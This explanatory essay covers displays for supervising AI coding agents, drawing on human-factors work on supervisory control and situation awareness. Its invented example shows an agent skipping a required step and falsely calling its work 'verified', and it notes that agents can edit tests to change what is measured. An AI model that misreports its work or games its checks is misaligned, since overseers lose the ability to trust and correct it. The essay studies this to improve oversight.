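# Displays for Supervising AI Agents: Showing Behaviour Directly or Through Logs and Summaries

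## What a person supervising AI agents has to see

An AI agent is a system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. A coding agent, for example, opens and edits files, runs commands and tests, and then writes a message about the result. The agent's supervisor is the person who watches it, checks its work and can redirect it. Supervisors mostly see the work through a display, which can show the work itself as it happens, list the agent's actions, show the current state in a picture, or describe the work in a few sentences. The choice of display affects what a busy supervisor knows about the work and whether they catch a mistake in it.

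Engineers faced this problem decades ago in power stations, refineries and aircraft. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) uses the term supervisory control for the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that otherwise runs automatically. The term is based on an analogy with an office, where staff turn a manager's general directives into detailed actions, then condense the detailed results into a summary for the manager. In an automated plant a computer does both jobs, so the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience.

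In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising automation is harder than it sounds. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator mainly to watch for faults and take over when one occurs. But an operator who no longer runs the process by hand loses practice and also loses track of the plant's current state. The automatic system can mask a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. The computer is used because it decides faster, and on more criteria, than a person can, so the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. Making operators write a log was a classic way to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

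Programmers have gone through a similar change in a few years. OpenAI's product announcement *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) describes a move from pairing with a single coding agent to supervising teams of agents on projects that last hours, days or weeks. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) call one form of this "parallel AI coding", in which a developer runs several independent sessions at once. They use "monitoring" to mean following live activity, noticing when a session finishes, fails, stalls or asks for input, and deciding which one needs a person.

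### An invented example

In this invented example, Ines maintains the software of an online shop and has three coding agents running in separate sessions. One is adding an export button to an admin page, and another is repairing a test that fails at random. The third has a riskier job, which is to write a script that moves customers' phone numbers from a free-text field into a proper column. Ines gave it four steps: write the script, try it on a copy of the real customer data, run the test suite, and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main code.

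The agent writes the script and runs the test suite, which contains forty made-up customers with neatly formatted phone numbers. Every test passes. It opens the pull request without doing the rehearsal, so nobody knows how the script will handle a real entry such as "ask for Marta". It reports success at 11:40, while Ines is answering a question from the export-button agent.

A *live view* shows the agent's work as it happens, such as its browser window, its terminal or a file changing line by line. On a live view, Ines would see the script take shape and the test results scroll past, but she would not see that the rehearsal was missing, because a skipped step produces nothing to display. To catch it, she would have to watch the whole run with the four steps in mind and notice at the end that one had not happened. She was looking at another session for part of the run.

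A *log* is a record of an agent's actions, which the software running the agent adds to as the agent makes each call. An entry typically holds the action, its target (a file, a command) and the result. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes the log from the agent's stated plan and closing message because the agent does not write the log. Suppose the phone-number log has 160 entries. Every command that touches a database names the test database, and the name of the copy never appears. The log contains all the evidence, but Ines still has to know to search for the copy's name, or else read the entries and infer what is missing.

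A *graphical overview* shows the state of one or more runs as shapes, colours and positions. The AI company Anthropic offers something similar for its coding agent, Claude Code. Its "agent view" is a single screen with one row per session. An icon's colour and animation show each session's state, and sessions that need a person appear at the top. On such a screen, Ines would see at a glance that the export-button agent is waiting for her and that the phone-number agent has finished. The phone-number agent's session has ended, but its position on the screen does not reflect the four steps. Agent view's "Completed" group also includes sessions that failed or that someone stopped, so the heading alone does not show how a run ended.

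A *summary* is a shorter account of a run, written by a person, a program or a model. A summary that an agent writes of its own work is a *self-report*. Ines's agent writes, "The phone-number migration is complete and verified. All 212 tests pass." The tests do pass, but the agent did not do enough to call the migration verified. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) use "unfaithful reporting" for false or unsupported claims that an agent makes about its own actions and results. Ines's case fits one of their categories, overstated task success, in which the agent claims an accomplishment that its own records do not establish, though it may also have made genuine edits and passed tests.

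*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) names two risks in summaries of agents' work, compression and substitution. In compression, a concise result replaces many steps and may hide where the decisive action occurred. In substitution, the system that acted also produces the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence. Plant operators had less reason to worry about substitution. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observe that research on trust in automation assumed a designer had specified what the operator would see, whereas an agent's plan, commentary and closing message come from the same process whose behaviour they describe. Having a different model write the summary only partly helps. In Anthropic's agent view, a small model writes the one-line summary in each row, but while a session is working, the row shows the session's own description of its current activity.

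Most products mix these forms. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses *trace* to mean the information a system gives about an agent's progress, which may include the plan, descriptions of the actions and the reasons for them, summaries, citations and screenshots. A trace may therefore contain the log, but it also contains text that the agent wrote. Magentic-UI, the interface used in the paper, shows a written list of steps beside a live view of the agent's browser, and an icon next to an action opens its screenshot. Moving from an overview to the evidence beneath it is called *drill-down*. Agent view also has drill-down, with one key to open a panel showing the session's latest output or question and another to open the full conversation.

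### Complete, raw and seen

A display can be raw, complete or easy to take in, and it can have any one of these properties without the others. People tend to call a live view or a log "raw" as praise, as if that also made it complete and easy to take in.

A display is *complete* if it contains everything that happened in the run, and *selective* if someone or something has left parts out. Completeness always depends on the kind of fact in question. For example, a log may contain every command an agent issued but omit a command's effect on another machine if that machine sent no message back.

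A *raw* display shows material as the software captured it, while a *processed* display shows material that a person, program or model has counted, sorted, coloured or reworded.

For a supervisor in a hurry, the most important property of a display is whether they can see the condition that matters or have to read about it. A *direct display* makes that condition visible, so the supervisor doesn't have to work it out from text or numbers. A *symbolic display* uses words, numbers or codes that the supervisor must read and interpret. A log is raw and symbolic, so even a complete log can leave all the interpretation to the reader.

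Live video can be raw without being direct. A camera on the outside of a chemical tank delivers raw pictures, but none of them shows the temperature of the liquid. A coding agent's screen is mostly text, so a supervisor watching it live is reading at whatever speed the text scrolls. A bar chart of commands per hour is graphical, and Ines can take it in at a glance, but it shows her only an abstraction, the number of commands. The phone-number agent's bar would look much the same with or without the rehearsal.

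Ines's fifth display is a board with a box for each of her four steps. A program fills a box only when the log contains the matching command. Three boxes are full and the one for the rehearsal is empty. The board is about as far from raw as a display can be and leaves out nearly everything in the run, but it is a direct display of whether the agent did all four steps. Ecological interface design, a method that shows the constraints of the work visually so that a violation can catch the eye, aims at displays of this type. However, somebody had to know in advance that the rehearsal mattered and write the rule for filling its box. A careless rule would fill the box for a command that opened the copy and closed it again.

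| Display of the phone-number run | Complete or selective | Raw or processed | Seen or read | The missing rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live view of the terminal | Complete only for someone who watches throughout | Raw | Mostly read | Never on the screen |
| Log | Complete for the agent's own actions | Raw | Read | There, as the absence of an entry |
| Overview of sessions | Selective | Processed | Seen | Has no place on the screen |
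| Self-report | Selective | Processed | Read | Lost behind the word "verified" |
| Board of required steps | Selective | Processed | Seen | An empty box |

The same display can show one condition directly and be useless for another. The icons in the overview of sessions show which agent is waiting for the supervisor better than any log could, but they cannot show whether an agent rehearsed the script. So a claim that graphical displays are better than text, or the reverse, has no clear meaning unless we know which condition the supervisor was supposed to notice.

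### Awareness, workload, error detection and overreliance

Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, define human oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to mitigate risks sufficiently. They say effective oversight depends on the overseer having access to the relevant knowledge, power to change what happens, self-control, and fitting intentions. Ines has the power, since she can refuse the pull request, and she wants the migration to go well. A display mostly affects whether she has the relevant knowledge.

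Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this sort of knowledge *situation awareness*. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, gave the account that most later work uses, and it has three levels:

- Level 1, perception: noticing the relevant elements of the situation. Ines notices that the session has ended and that the tests passed.
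- Level 2, comprehension: understanding what those elements mean for one's goals. Here that would be the realisation that the suite contains only made-up customers, so the script has never met a real entry.
- Level 3, projection: anticipating what comes next. If Ines approves the pull request today, the script will run on the live customer table tonight and may spoil some of the numbers.

Ines can fully reach the first level without reaching either of the other two, and a screen of status icons is likely to leave her there. Endsley treats attention and working memory as the critical limits on how much of a situation a person can take in and interpret.

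*Workload* is the demand that tasks place on a supervisor's limited attention and time. Ines has three sessions to follow, a question to answer and 160 log entries she could be reading. Sheridan and Hennessy conjectured that the more conversions an operator has to perform, for example from signal to symbol or from rule to action, the more complex the system feels and the greater the workload. Reading the log takes several conversions, because Ines has to work out which database a command names, which of her four steps that database belongs to, and whether the step took place. Sheridan and Hennessy accepted that operators who cannot cope with the detail need somebody or something to condense it. They thought the best solution was probably to offer two modes, one closer to the details and one that works through an intermediary, "an honest and trustworthy broker". An agent that summarises its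 own run is also an intermediary, but it is not independent of the run and may have a stake in how the run is described.

*Error detection* is noticing that an agent's action or result is wrong. If Ines sends back the phone-number work, that is a hit, and if she lets it through, that is a miss. If she sends back the export button, which works, that is a false alarm. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or successful work inaccurately, so a supervisor may be right about one of the work and the report and wrong about the other. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) covers another target, the consequential choices an agent makes during a long run without bringing them to the user's attention, some of which the user would have approved.

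*Overreliance* is accepting an agent's wrong result as right. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for people who design AI products, includes incomplete outputs as well as incorrect ones, so accepting a run with a skipped step counts. Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (2024) defines the goal as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, so under-reliance is also a failure. Ines could avoid every miss by redoing all three agents' work herself, but then the agents would save her no work. A miss also happens earlier than overreliance. Ines may overlook the missing rehearsal at 11:40 and still find it at two o'clock, when she reads through the pull request. She has over-relied on the agent only if she approves the pull request.

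## What theory predicts for direct displays, logs and summaries

### Gibson's direct perception

Ines sees the missing rehearsal as an empty box on the board, but she has to infer it from the log. The theory behind that difference began with James Gibson, an American psychologist who studied how people and animals see their surroundings. On Gibson's account, a tired walker sees a rock as somewhere to sit, without measuring it, recalling the length of their own legs and calculating whether it would make a seat. Gibson called such a possibility for action an *affordance*, and *direct perception* means perceiving one from what is visible, without reasoning. Many psychologists reject the strong form of this claim and hold that the brain does a great deal of computing that the viewer never notices. The argument about displays needs only the weaker claim that people make some judgements at once,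 with little effort, and others through deliberate steps.

The engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen applied the idea to control rooms. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (1990), they borrowed a distinction between two kinds of measuring instrument. A ruler gives only length, so a person who wants the area of a lake on a map has to know some geometry and calculate it. A polar planimeter gives the area when its user traces the lake's outline. Vicente and Rasmussen complained that control rooms worked like the ruler, with one dial for each sensor, and left operators to do the calculations. They compared this to tying shoes by typing commands to two robot arms while watching fifteen meters that show the positions of the laces, arms and shoe. A broken lace would be hard to notice from the meters. An agent's log is built in much the same way, since nothing in it combines the entries.

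Designers use the word "direct" to mean several things, which causes confusion here. *Direct Manipulation, Direct Engagement, and Direct Perception* (Flach, 1988) compares three of these meanings. Direct manipulation is acting on objects on the screen, such as dragging a file into a folder instead of typing a command. Direct engagement is the feeling of handling the thing itself rather than a computer. A live terminal may give Ines some of that feeling without any direct perception of the missing step.

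Looking at a screen is always less direct than looking at a physical object. Vicente and Rasmussen treated directness as a matter of degree. They pointed out that a person looking at a rock can walk round it and check, while a person looking at a display sees only the properties somebody chose to show, and so has "to trust the designer."

### Signals, signs and symbols

Rasmussen came to displays through accidents. At Risø, a Danish national laboratory, researchers had started in the 1960s with the reliability of nuclear equipment. They then reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents, and found that operators made the fatal errors in situations that were unfamiliar to them and that designers hadn't foreseen. So Rasmussen wanted to know how people act in familiar situations and what changes in strange ones. He distinguished three ways:

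- In *skill-based* behaviour a person responds smoothly to continuous *signals*, as a driver does in keeping to a lane.
- In *rule-based* behaviour a familiar cue, or *sign*, sets off a stored rule, as a red light makes the driver stop.
- In *knowledge-based* behaviour the person treats what they see as *symbols* and reasons with them, using some idea of how the system works.

The same marks on a screen can serve as a signal, a sign or a symbol. If Ines watches the test counter climb and feels that it has slowed, she is using it as a signal. If she sees "212 passed" and approves the change because that is what she does when tests pass, she is using it as a sign. If she asks what the 212 tests cover and remembers the forty made-up customers, she is using it as a symbol, and she finds the problem only in this third case.

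A sign is reliable only while the conditions behind it hold. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Operators there judged the amount of cooling water by the water level in one vessel, the pressurizer, which usually worked. Once the coolant began to boil and steam pockets formed, the level no longer tracked the amount of water, but the operators kept using it and concluded that there was plenty. Vicente and Rasmussen call this a procedural trap. "All tests pass" can trap a supervisor in the same way, since it is a good sign of working code only while the tests resemble the real job.

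They still argued for relying on perception because it is fast, takes little effort and runs in parallel, while reasoning is slow, laborious and goes one step at a time. Reasoning also strains working memory, so it is prone to error. They cited a size-judging task that the psychologist Egon Brunswik gave in two versions, one done by eye and one by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the spread of answers was over ten times as wide as by eye, where answers were rarely exact but always close.

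### Ecological interface design

The design method that came out of this work aims for a display that doesn't make people think harder than the job requires, but supports hard thinking when it's needed. Vicente and Rasmussen's 1992 paper gives one principle for each way of behaving. For skills, people should act directly on the displayed objects, and small visual elements should group into larger ones, as small movements do in skilled action. For rules, each constraint of the work should always match its own cue on the display. For reasoning, the display should show the whole structure of the work, so that operators don't have to hold it in memory.

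A *constraint* here is a relationship that holds as long as the system is working properly. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator can detect a fault by detecting a broken constraint. This is possible only if the display includes every variable in that constraint. Nobody knows beforehand which constraint will break, so the display has to cover all the constraints that matter to the system's goals. Rasmussen's tool for finding them is the *abstraction hierarchy*, which describes one system at several levels. For each item, the level above gives the reason for it and the level below gives the means. Five levels proved useful for process plants. The last column below is an invented application to Ines's migration.

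| Level | Water tank in a plant | Phone-number migration |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Deliver water on demand, safely | Every customer's number in its own column |
| Abstract function | Mass coming in, going out and stored | Records read, converted and set aside |
| Generalized function | Filling, storing, draining | Parsing, writing, rehearsing, testing |
| Physical function | Pumps and valves and their settings | Script, databases, test suite, permissions |
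| Physical form | Where the parts are and how they look | File names, line numbers, table names |

People who repair things tend to move down such a hierarchy. A technician repairing a dead television, for example, decides that the power supply has failed and then looks only at its parts. An agent's log covers the bottom two rows thoroughly, while a self-report mostly covers the top one. Ines would need to connect the two herself.

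### A leak as a shape and as numbers

In a hypothetical plant, a tank with straight sides and a floor of two square metres takes in 10 litres of water a second and lets out 6. The remaining 4 litres should raise the level by 12 centimetres a minute. Then a joint underneath starts to leak 1.5 litres a second, and the level rises by only 7.5 centimetres a minute.

An operator with a numerical panel reads an inflow of 10.0 litres per second, an outflow of 6.0 and a level of 140.0 centimetres, which rises to 147.5 a minute later. All of these values are ordinary. To find the leak, the operator has to subtract the outflow from the inflow, multiply by 60 to get the 240 litres that should have stayed in the tank, subtract the earlier level from the current one, multiply the rise by the floor area to get the 150 litres that did stay, and compare the two volumes. To carry out these five steps, the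 operator must remember the earlier level, know the floor area and have some reason to suspect the tank.

The other operator has a drawing with four sides. A program makes the top edge as long as the inflow, and the bottom edge as long as the outflow plus the rate at which the tank is filling, which it calculates from the level. In a sound tank the top edge is 10 units long and the bottom edge is 6 + 4 = 10, so the figure is a rectangle. If someone turns the pumps down, the figure gets narrower but stays a rectangle. With the leak, the bottom edge is 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 units long and the sides lean inwards. The operator can respond to the lean as a familiar sign, or treat it as a symbol and work out that 1.5 litres a second are going somewhere the meters don't cover.

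An inflow meter that reads 1.5 litres too high produces the same lean as the leak. The shape therefore shows that something is wrong, but the operator has to look lower in the hierarchy for the cause. Vicente and Rasmussen also conceded that sensor noise makes even a healthy system deviate a little from its model. On a real display, the rectangle would move slightly even without a fault, and a small enough leak could not be told apart from that movement.

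The program did the five steps of arithmetic before drawing the shape. A plain line of text reading "unaccounted for: 1.5 litres a second" would spare the operator the same steps, although they would still have to find it among the other numbers and know that it should be zero. An experiment that compares the shape with unprocessed readings therefore measures the combined benefit of calculating the right quantity and drawing it.

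### What load should do to each display

Reasoning goes one step at a time, so it takes Ines's time away from her other sessions. Perceiving a familiar shape takes very little time. The advantage of a direct display over a symbolic one should therefore grow as the supervisor gets busier. It may vanish or even reverse when the supervisor has one agent and plenty of time, because careful reading yields exact answers more often than a glance does. Theory also limits the advantage to people who know the display well, since nobody has a stored response to a cue they have never seen.

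A live view has a different weakness, which is that a message can disappear before the supervisor sees it. Suppose Ines watches each of her three sessions for five minutes in turn, and an error message stays on one of the screens for 20 seconds before newer text pushes it off. She has that screen in front of her while the message is showing only if the message appears during a particular 320 seconds of each 900-second cycle, a chance of about 36 per cent, and even then she might not notice it. A log keeps the message, so she can still find it an hour later, but she has to go and look. A board with an empty box avoids both problems for the conditions it covers, because the box stays empty until somebody deals with it.

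The theory's predictions are least favourable for summaries. A summary saves a great deal of reading, but its readers tend to overlook whatever its writer left out. Vicente and Rasmussen's 1992 review includes a study in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the ways a system could fail, with some categories removed. People tended to ignore the missing categories, an effect the researchers called "out of sight, out of mind". The effect was weaker, though still present, when the experimenters told people to consider causes that were not shown, and technical experts did no better than novices. In another study, on management decisions, people who worked from a deliberately incomplete decision diagram did worse than people who had no diagram.

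So a summary that skips the rehearsal could leave Ines worse off than no summary, if she would otherwise have asked herself what might have gone wrong. The same finding counts against her board, which has boxes for only four kinds of mistake. When all four are full, she may be less likely to think of a fifth. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause more important when the diagram split it into two branches. An agent may therefore get more credit for testing if it reports "wrote tests", "ran tests" and "all tests pass" on separate lines than if it reports the same work on one line.

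### How much of an agent's work a person can read

Reading everything would avoid these problems, but no one has time to do it. According to Long and colleagues, coding agents produce 33.9 to 46.8 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, roughly three quarters of an English word.

The reading speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction. That is just under 4 words a second, or 5.3 tokens a second at 0.75 words per token. The agents' speeds come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The median speed was 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for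 Codex.

Both medians cover only the time when the model is generating text. Tools, such as test runs and file searches, take about 60 per cent of the time between a request and its answer. The models in the collection produced 186.9 million tokens over the 2,783 hours they spent on requests, a slower average of about 19 tokens a second. The table gives the share of the output that a supervisor could read if they did nothing else. Its last column assumes three sessions at once, the most common number among the developers Long and colleagues interviewed.

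| Speed of each agent | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code while generating, 46.8 tokens a second | 11% | 4% |
| Codex while generating, 33.9 tokens a second | 16% | 5% |
| Average over working time, about 19 tokens a second | 28% | 9% |

Even in the table's most favourable row, a developer leaves more than 70 per cent of one agent's output unread. The average request in the collection took 4.3 minutes. At 19 tokens a second, an agent would produce about 4,800 tokens in that time, which would take 15 minutes to read. The median request took only 38 seconds, so a developer could keep up with many small jobs.

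These shares are rough and could be too low or too high. About two fifths of Codex's output was reasoning that the software stores in encrypted form, so nobody could read it in the log. But a full log also includes what the tools returned. At the median step, a model took in about 875 tokens of new material, much of it from tools, and wrote 214. Program output is also probably slower to read than the non-fiction in Brysbaert's studies. Scanning for particular words is faster, and it is the only faster method for which Brysbaert found evidence. An older estimate in the same review puts scanning at 650 words a minute, which would cover 31 per cent of one Claude Code session and 10 per cent of three.

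The chance of catching a mistake depends on the kind of mistake and where the supervisor looks, as well as how much she reads. If a mistake is in one place and Ines reads 4 per cent of the log at random, she has a 4 per cent chance of reading the part that contains it. Her chance would be much higher if she knew where to look. A skipped step leaves no entry, so reading part of the log can't show that it is missing. In practice, anyone supervising three agents reads only a sample of the text, and the display largely determines which sample.

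### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers have a formula for the number of machines that one person can handle, and designers of agent software face the same question. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called that number *fan-out*. They started from the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, here called neglect time, and the time a person then needs to deal with it, here called interaction time:

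*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time*

If Ines's agents can each work alone for 12 minutes and then need 4 minutes of her attention, the fan-out is (12 + 4) / 4 = 4. She can attend to four agents in turn and return to the first just as it needs her again. This is an upper limit, because the formula leaves out the time she loses switching between tasks and the time agents spend waiting when two need her at once.

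It also ignores the mistakes she misses. Suppose Ines stops reading the changes and reads only the summaries, which takes 1 minute per agent. Fan-out rises to 13 / 1 = 13. Suppose also, with invented figures, that one result in ten contains a serious mistake, and that she catches 80 per cent of those in a 4-minute check and 30 per cent in a 1-minute check. In an hour of 4-minute checks she reviews 15 results and misses 0.3 serious mistakes on average. In an hour of 1-minute checks she reviews 60 results and misses 4.2, or fourteen times as many mistakes, while running about three times as many agents.

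Neglect time, or how long a system can safely go without attention, is hard to measure for the same reason. When a robot gets lost, it stops or wanders off, so people can see that its performance has dropped. The phone-number agent skipped its rehearsal and carried on at full speed, so its measured neglect time would have been misleadingly long.

### Laws of nature and people's intentions

The tank's rectangle works because the law of conservation of mass holds whatever breaks in the plant. For that reason, Vicente and Rasmussen thought in 1990 that such laws could guide operators even through faults no designer had imagined. The main objection to using the method for software agents is that no such law governs their work. A pull request is right if it does what Ines wants, and she may not have said everything she wants, or may change her mind. Rasmussen later placed kinds of work along a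 range, with power stations near the end governed by natural laws, and offices and libraries nearer the end governed by intentions.

The usual reply is that laws are only one kind of constraint. Vicente and Rasmussen wrote in 1992 that in principle any constraints will do, provided the designer can describe them and turn them into something visible, and they counted legal and organizational policies among the possible sources. An agent's work has plenty of these:

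- Permissions limit which files and systems the agent may touch. A designer can draw them as a boundary on a map of the project, and a change outside the boundary stands out.
- Dependencies fix an order. The new column has to exist before any code reads from it. Long and colleagues' tool draws such links between tasks as a graph, and separately marks tasks that would edit the same file.
- Tests state what the program must do with particular inputs.
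- Task requirements include Ines's four steps.

Some of these are close to conservation laws. Suppose the customer table has 18,000 phone entries. Each should end up either converted or set aside as empty, so the two counts should total 18,000, and the same four-sided figure can show whether they do. If the script converts 16,900 entries and sets aside 700, the bottom edge is 400 short and the sides lean. This is a better display than the board of steps, for a reason Vicente and Rasmussen gave when they compared their hierarchy with a rival method that models what operators do. A list of expected actions helps with expected trouble, but the balance describes the customer table itself, so it would also expose records lost after a skipped rehearsal, a faulty script or an accident that Ines never thought of.

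The reply has limits. If the script turns "0147 ask for Marta, not 0174" into 0174, the entry counts as converted and the rectangle stays perfect, but the shop rings the wrong number. If Ines had asked for duplicates to be removed, the rectangle's sides would lean even though nothing was wrong, because the balance holds only when she wants every record kept. A coding agent can also change the thing being measured, for instance by editing the test suite, whereas nothing in a plant can change the conservation of mass. The argument from constraints is therefore strong for permissions, which software can enforce, and good for counts and dependencies. It is weaker for tests, which cover only the cases someone wrote down, and it hardly applies to whether the agent built what Ines had in mind. Vicente and Rasmussen devised the method mainly for events that nobody foresaw, and a display of written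 requirements loses much of that protection.

In 1992 Vicente and Rasmussen called it an open question whether ecological interface design would work outside process control. Their reasons for optimism included a library search system that users liked, but that is weak evidence that the method helps people catch errors. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed uses of the method and found that designers had since applied it widely.

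Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, proposed it for tools that write code and text. They want such tools to follow the natural order of a task, for instance by holding back long blocks of code while a programmer is still planning the overall design. They also recommend showing each suggestion at several levels at once, from an outline in plain steps to the finished code, so that people can use the level they need. The tool should also show how a suggestion affects the rest of the program, they suggest.

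The suggestion about levels is recognisably the abstraction hierarchy, and it would help Ines get from "migration complete" down to the database commands. But Simkute and colleagues were considering assistants that suggest code while a person types, and they proposed a design direction without testing it. They also ask that a system behave consistently with users' mental models, preferences and expectations. That is sensible advice, but in the original method the designer starts from how the work really behaves. If Ines expects passing tests to mean a safe migration, a display that fits her expectation will confirm her mistake. Flach, Vicente and colleagues (1998) made the same distinction in *An Ecological Approach to Interface Design*, where they contrasted user-centred design with their own use-centred approach.

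Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2015) wrote *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* to clear up misconceptions that arose as the method spread from process control to other fields. The founding papers don't support one easy misconception, that an ecological display makes difficult work so simple that anyone can use the display without training. Vicente and Rasmussen argued in 1992 that a complex process needs complex control, and that the designer, the machine or the operator has to handle the complexity. In 1990 they said that the interface alone would not be enough and that operators would still need instruction, above all for faults.

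They could assume rigorous training and daily work with one interface to one process, which is how an operator learns to see a leaning shape as a leak. Ines's three agents have three different jobs, and those jobs will be different tomorrow. The condition a designer would have to draw for her changes with every task, so the designer can give her a familiar shape only for things that stay the same across tasks, such as permissions, record counts and the order of steps.

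## How awareness, workload and error detection are measured

Theory predicts that Ines will notice the missing rehearsal more readily on a board with an empty box than in a log, and that this difference will grow as she gets busier. Testing this requires measuring what she knows, how heavy her workload is and which mistakes she catches. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, counted 38 tools for measuring awareness alone and found little evidence on how well most of them work.

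### Asking people what they know

The most thoroughly tested tool is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley devised for simulators. The researcher stops the simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens, asks questions and then resumes. The simulator records the true state, so the researcher can mark each answer right or wrong. The questions cover perception, comprehension and projection, which are Endsley's three levels of awareness. The researcher could ask Ines which sessions have finished (perception), what kind of data the phone-number script has run on so far (comprehension), and what would happen to the customer table if she merged the change now (projection).

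The recommended procedure allows no freezes in the first three minutes. After that, there are at least two or three freezes at random moments, three to six minutes apart. Each freeze includes 10 to 15 questions and lasts no more than two minutes.

SAGAT blanks the screens before asking its questions, so it measures what people remember. That makes it awkward for comparing displays, because a good display saves people from having to remember. Ines could rely on the board for the state of the four steps and do badly on a question about them while it is hidden. Sarter and Woods, two researchers sceptical of the concept of situation awareness, pointed out in 1995 that the questions also act as prompts. If a researcher asks Ines whether the agent tried the script on the copy, she will look for the rehearsal as soon as her screens come back, so the rest of her session no longer shows whether the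 display would have led her to it.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a researcher asks one question at a time while the work continues, without freezing the task or blanking the screens, and records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. People who know the answer or where to find it reply quickly, so displays that make facts easy to find score better. SPAM is weakest at busy moments because people may put off a question until they are ready for it, which is usually when things are quiet.

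*Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that SAGAT detected a difference that researchers expected from theory in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that followed the procedure properly. SPAM did so in 64 per cent. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM's questions hurt performance or raised workload. None of 11 studies found this for SAGAT, which is surprising because SAGAT freezes the task. These figures favour SAGAT, but they come from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. Published studies may also use better questions than people write in practice, and both methods depend on the quality of their questions.

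### Asking people how aware they feel

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, is a short questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they could supply, and how well they understood what was going on. The usual score is:

*awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)*

Suppose Ines fills in SART at 11:40, having read that the migration is "complete and verified". On a seven-point scale she gives 3 for demand, 5 for supply and 6 for understanding, which gives a score of 6 − (3 − 5) = 8. Her score is high even though she doesn't know that the script has never processed a real entry, because she can't mark herself down for a gap she hasn't noticed. SART takes little effort to administer and doesn't interrupt the work, which helps explain why researchers use it so much.

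Self-rated and probed awareness mostly do not agree. A few of the studies reviewed in *Measuring Situation Awareness* found moderate correlations between SART and the probes, but most found no statistically significant correlation. In one study, people who rated themselves higher on SART were more confident in their answers to the probes but got fewer right. Endsley concludes that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. Here too, most of the evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews, although other teams ran many of the underlying studies.

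Ratings can miss differences in performance, as *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, by Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, shows. In this online experiment, 180 people defended cities from missiles in a simple game. They were divided into six groups of 30, and each group had a different visual aid. In the sessions where people had only the visual aid, the group that saw the agent's planned path between targets hit 59 per cent of the threatening missiles, while the group that saw threats marked by priority hit 74 per cent. Neither SART scores nor workload ratings differed significantly between the groups.

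Awareness, even when measured with probes, is only loosely related to how well people do the job. Endsley's 2021 review reported an average correlation of about 0.46 between awareness and performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, pointed out that this average excluded non-significant results, about half of those reported. Using all 241 results from 38 of the same papers, they got 0.29. A fuller analysis of 678 results from 77 papers put the average at 0.26, with individual results plausibly anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60. A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in awareness account for about 7 per cent of the differences in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, also found a positive link and called it moderate. Experiments on whether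 a display helps people catch mistakes should therefore count the mistakes they catch.

### Measuring workload

The standard workload questionnaire is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also choose which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload, and the researcher weights the ratings by those choices. Many researchers skip this step and average the six ratings, which gives the "raw" TLX. Either way, a single score for a ten-minute run can't show that the supervisor was idle for eight minutes and overloaded for two.

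NASA-TLX also overlaps with SART. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of ratings by licensed control-room operators. SART's demand and supply ratings correlated with the TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort, and only understanding was distinct. A display that makes work feel easier can therefore raise a person's SART score even if they know no more than before. In the paper's own experiment, 18 people watched for hazards around simulated cars and drones. They rated their awareness higher when the screens were off and a vibrating vest marked where the hazards were than when they had the screens alone. The vest may well have been the better display, but the ratings can't show whether it improved people's awareness or only made them feel better informed.

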